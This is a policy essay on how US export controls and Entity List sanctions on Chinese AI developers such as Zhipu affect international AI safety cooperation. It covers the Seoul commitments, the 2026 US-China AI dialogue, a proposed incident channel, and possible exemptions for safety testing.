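Z.AI, then known as Zhipu, was the first Chinese company to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 developers made in Seoul in May 2024, according to Geopolitechs. The signatories promised to publish how they assess serious risks and when they would decide not to release a model. Eight months later, BIS listed Zhipu for advancing China's military modernisation. The listing is compatible with Zhipu's commitments, since a company can test its models carefully and also work for the military, but it restricted the only Chinese company that had signed them.

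MLex's *Addition of China's Zhipu to US entity list to hit international cooperation* (2025) predicted damage the day after the listing. Yet three weeks later MLex (2025) reported that two more Chinese developers, MiniMax and 01.ai, had signed the same commitments. The listing evidently didn't stop them, but they may have decided to sign before it, and a summit in Paris the week after that report gave them a reason to sign quickly.

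Chinese developers also have a domestic alternative, a set of safety commitments organised by a Chinese government think tank. Seventeen companies were the first to sign it. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, found these commitments very similar to the Seoul promises. Both include red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. A listing doesn't stop a company from making either set of promises, but it may make it harder for outsiders to check whether the company keeps them.

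Z.AI kept up at least some contact with foreign safety groups. The *AI Safety Index* (2025) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, gave the company a D overall in December. Its score of 1.12 was slightly above DeepSeek's 1.02 and Alibaba's 0.98, although neither of those companies was on the Entity List. Z.AI got a D− for its safety framework, while the other two failed. Z.AI had also indicated that it was developing a plan for existential risks, which are dangers that could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its future. The differences between the companies are too small to show that signing in Seoul made Z.AI safer, or that its listing did no harm.

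In 2026 CAISI, the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre, assessed the capabilities, security and safeguards of GLM-5.2, a model made by Z.AI, which the department had already put on the Entity List. CAISI ran its own tests and used results that Z.AI had reported, so the assessment did not require a joint project.

Testing a model after release is much less useful if anyone can download it, because the developer can't take back the copies. If American testers find a dangerous weakness in an open-weight model a month before release, its developer can fix it or hold the model back. The private exchanges that a listing discourages are therefore most valuable for open-weight models, which Chinese developers often publish.

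The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence had a different role, bringing scientists together. In March 2024 it co-hosted a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series in which Chinese and Western scientists agree on public statements. BIS listed the academy a year later. No good public record shows whether it lost partners or invitations as a result. Americans can still attend a discussion with its staff and sign a public statement, but they would need to be careful about what unpublished work they share.

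Chinese safety organisations had limited access to official Western networks even before these listings. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes began in November 2024 without China. In February 2025 China launched its own counterpart to the institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). If listed organisations do the association's technical work, American testers may need licences to share unpublished tools with them.

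### Talks and tighter controls in 2026

The US and Chinese governments held an AI meeting in Geneva in May 2024. MacCarthy and Schonander say it went badly because the US sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign policy officials, so the discussion drifted into politics and trade. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The first AI dialogue under the Trump administration was still only a plan in July 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026).

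The talks then progressed quickly, and so did American pressure on Chinese AI firms.

| 2026 | Talks | Pressure on Chinese AI firms |
|---|---|---|
| May | Trump and Xi agree in Beijing to hold a government dialogue on AI | BIS restates that chips for Chinese companies' foreign offices need a licence |
| June and July | Officials plan talks for September | The Pentagon adds Alibaba and Baidu to its list |
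| September | The two governments announce a dialogue and an incident channel | Three US agencies accuse six Chinese companies of distillation |
| October and November | Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen | The Treasury drafts its investment ban; BIS issues the headquarters-based compute rule |

The compute rule took effect on 19 November, the last scheduled day of the regional summit that brought Presidents Trump and Xi to Shenzhen. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side had explained how this would work.

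Controls don't make talks impossible. Beijing agreed to the dialogue a few weeks after the distillation accusations, though it might have agreed to more without them. The announcement had little substance. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the official texts from both capitals, in which the governments promise an exchange of views on risks and benefits and a channel for incidents. The American text calls the technology "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term, while the Chinese text calls it AI.

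Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent was more specific and said he expected the United States and China to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). That would cover some of the cooperation that a listing makes difficult between companies, since officials could describe their testing methods to each other without putting an American developer in direct contact with a listed one.

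The proposed incident channel would cover AI incidents that threaten national security, according to Lim and Kok (2026) in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. But Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would qualify and what each side would have to tell the other.

Sanctions could also discourage Beijing from using the channel. A government should report an accident at one of its laboratories only if

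benefit of reporting > cost of disclosure + p × cost of new restrictions

where p is the probability that the report leads to new restrictions. Suppose American help would be worth 10 to Beijing, the embarrassment would cost 4 and a new restriction would cost 50. Beijing should then report the accident only if p is below (10 − 4)/50, or 12 per cent. It has reason to take that risk seriously, because American officials had reportedly approved DeepSeek's listing and held it back. A report of a serious failure at DeepSeek could easily revive it.

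### Does pressure on China make AI safer?

Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants tighter export controls to keep the largest possible lead over China. He also wants the two countries to agree on safety measures that would limit China's AI development and, to a lesser extent, America's. Anthropic has also asked for stricter controls. A leading developer that isn't afraid of being overtaken can spend longer on tests and safeguards. For example, Anthropic announced Mythos on 7 April and waited until 9 June to release Fable for general use, which gave the selected organisations nine weeks to start fixing their software. If a Chinese developer had published an equally capable open-weight model in April, attackers could have had it too.

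But a lead over China gives a company time only if its American rivals are also behind:

usable lead = the smaller of its lead over American rivals and its lead over Chinese rivals

Export controls can create time for safety work, but competition among American developers will probably use up much of it unless an agreement or a law binds them too. For example, a company that is six months ahead of China and one month ahead of its nearest American rival can pause for only one month before losing its lead. Extending its lead over China to nine months doesn't change that. In July 2026, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause development at danger thresholds, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

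Washington might also use sanctions as leverage. A commentary from Fudan University, in Shanghai, noted that American and Chinese trade negotiators were coordinating the AI talks and predicted that the talks would tend to focus on export controls. Washington could, in principle, offer China more chips in return for safety tests on Chinese models. MacCarthy and Schonander reject such a trade, and McGuire also wants export controls kept out of the safety talks.

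The US government has held back controls before to ease tensions with Beijing, but neither the suspension of the Affiliates Rule nor the reported delay in listing DeepSeek is known to have brought a safety concession. It would also struggle to make a credible offer to remove a firm from the Entity List, because one department's objection is enough to keep the firm there. A broad restriction gives even less leverage over individual firms, because a firm such as Z.AI couldn't escape it by testing its models more carefully.

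The main argument against sanctions is that they would damage trust and personal contact between researchers. Delip Rao of the University of Pennsylvania told The Wire China that it would be "a massive loss" if researchers stopped exchanging ideas across borders. A safety researcher who knows a colleague in Beijing can ask about a strange test result long before either government would consider it an incident. Fear of investigation has already reduced such contact, and a mass listing could add to that fear.

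Restrictions may also push China to build its own institutions. Asia Times (2026) reports that in July China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly in the Global South. These partnerships could lead to a second set of safety standards. But China would have many commercial and diplomatic reasons to want partners even without the restrictions.

So far, formal cooperation has suffered less from sanctions than these warnings suggest. Chinese companies signed the Seoul commitments after Zhipu's listing, and the governments agreed to talk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Singer and Munga, 2026), which the Carnegie Endowment describes as the largest global collaboration on the subject to date, also shows that international work on safety continues. Sanctions are more likely to harm informal and technical contact, and this harm is easy to underestimate because such contact leaves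 few public traces.

Some opponents of cooperation worry that it would help China catch up. Bucknall and colleagues give the fullest account of this risk among the sources here, although they favour some joint work. Sharing methods that get the most out of a model, or detailed knowledge of weapons, does carry this risk. But Bucknall and colleagues rate no area as more than a moderate risk, and Chinese developers already learn far more from American models through distillation than they would from discussing how to define an AI incident.

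Former officials argue in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) that safety talks also give the United States valuable insight into China's progress, risks and weaknesses. That insight matters more if the headquarters-based compute rule pushes Chinese training out of American officials' sight.

### Exemptions and other remedies

BIS could make safety work with firms on the Entity List easier without removing any of them. It could review unpublished safety tests, incident details and software fixes case by case, as it agreed to do in 2019 for gear that protects against chemical or biological agents. It has also exempted commercial recommender systems from the headquarters-based compute rule, so it could presumably exempt safety testing too.

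Case-by-case review would still be too slow for an urgent warning. A licence exception, which lets exporters skip the application if they meet set conditions, would be faster. Since most existing exceptions don't apply to listed firms, BIS would have to state that the new one does. Defining safety work narrowly enough would be harder. The exception could cover incident reports and fixes for known weaknesses, but exclude methods for improving a model's performance and any test that reveals how to build a weapon.

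If the Treasury ever put major AI developers on the SDN list, it would need to issue a general licence at the same time, which lets anyone carry out a defined kind of transaction without applying. The licence should cover peer review, joint public papers and incident reports. Without it, a conference or company would have to stop such work at once and wait for individual permission. There is no sign yet that either agency is preparing such an exemption.

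The notice that listed Zhipu contains a precedent for a more ambitious approach. In it, BIS removed the three Indian nuclear organisations from the list but kept the restrictions on reactors outside international inspection and on plants that reprocess or enrich nuclear fuel. BIS could similarly relax some restrictions on a Chinese laboratory that accepted outside safety tests, which would at least give a listed firm a reason to cooperate. But India is a friendly country, and nuclear inspectors have decades of experience that AI testers lack.

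A neutral host, such as a research institute in Singapore, could help with visas and politics. But it would still be subject to American law, because the Entity List also covers re-exports from third countries. The institute would need a licence to pass controlled American test software to Z.AI, just as a Californian laboratory would.

The institute could avoid much of this problem by running the test itself. Z.AI would give it an unreleased model, an American tester would give it secret questions, and neither would see the other's material. Z.AI would then receive its score and a general warning about any serious weakness. Early experiments suggest that secure computing systems can keep the test data private. The arrangement should especially suit open-weight developers, since they lose little by sharing a model they plan to publish a few weeks later. American companies with closed models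 would lose much more if the institute leaked their weights.

Government channels avoid most of the restrictions on private companies, but they depend on officials who understand the technology. MacCarthy and Schonander recommend regular exchanges between technical experts, with senior officials present and no bargaining over chips. They take the idea of "parallel" action, in which each country adopts safety measures it wants anyway, from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment. Parallel action is modest, but it can survive new sanctions because neither side's precautions depend on a concession from the other.

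The US government should also promise in writing not to use a Chinese report to the incident channel as evidence for listing the company involved, and the Chinese government should make a similar promise about American firms. Aviation regulators offer pilots some protection for reporting mistakes because pilots would otherwise report fewer of them. The promises would be hard to enforce, since officials could always find another reason to list a company. The US promise would be more believable if BIS put it into its regulations before the first serious report arrived.
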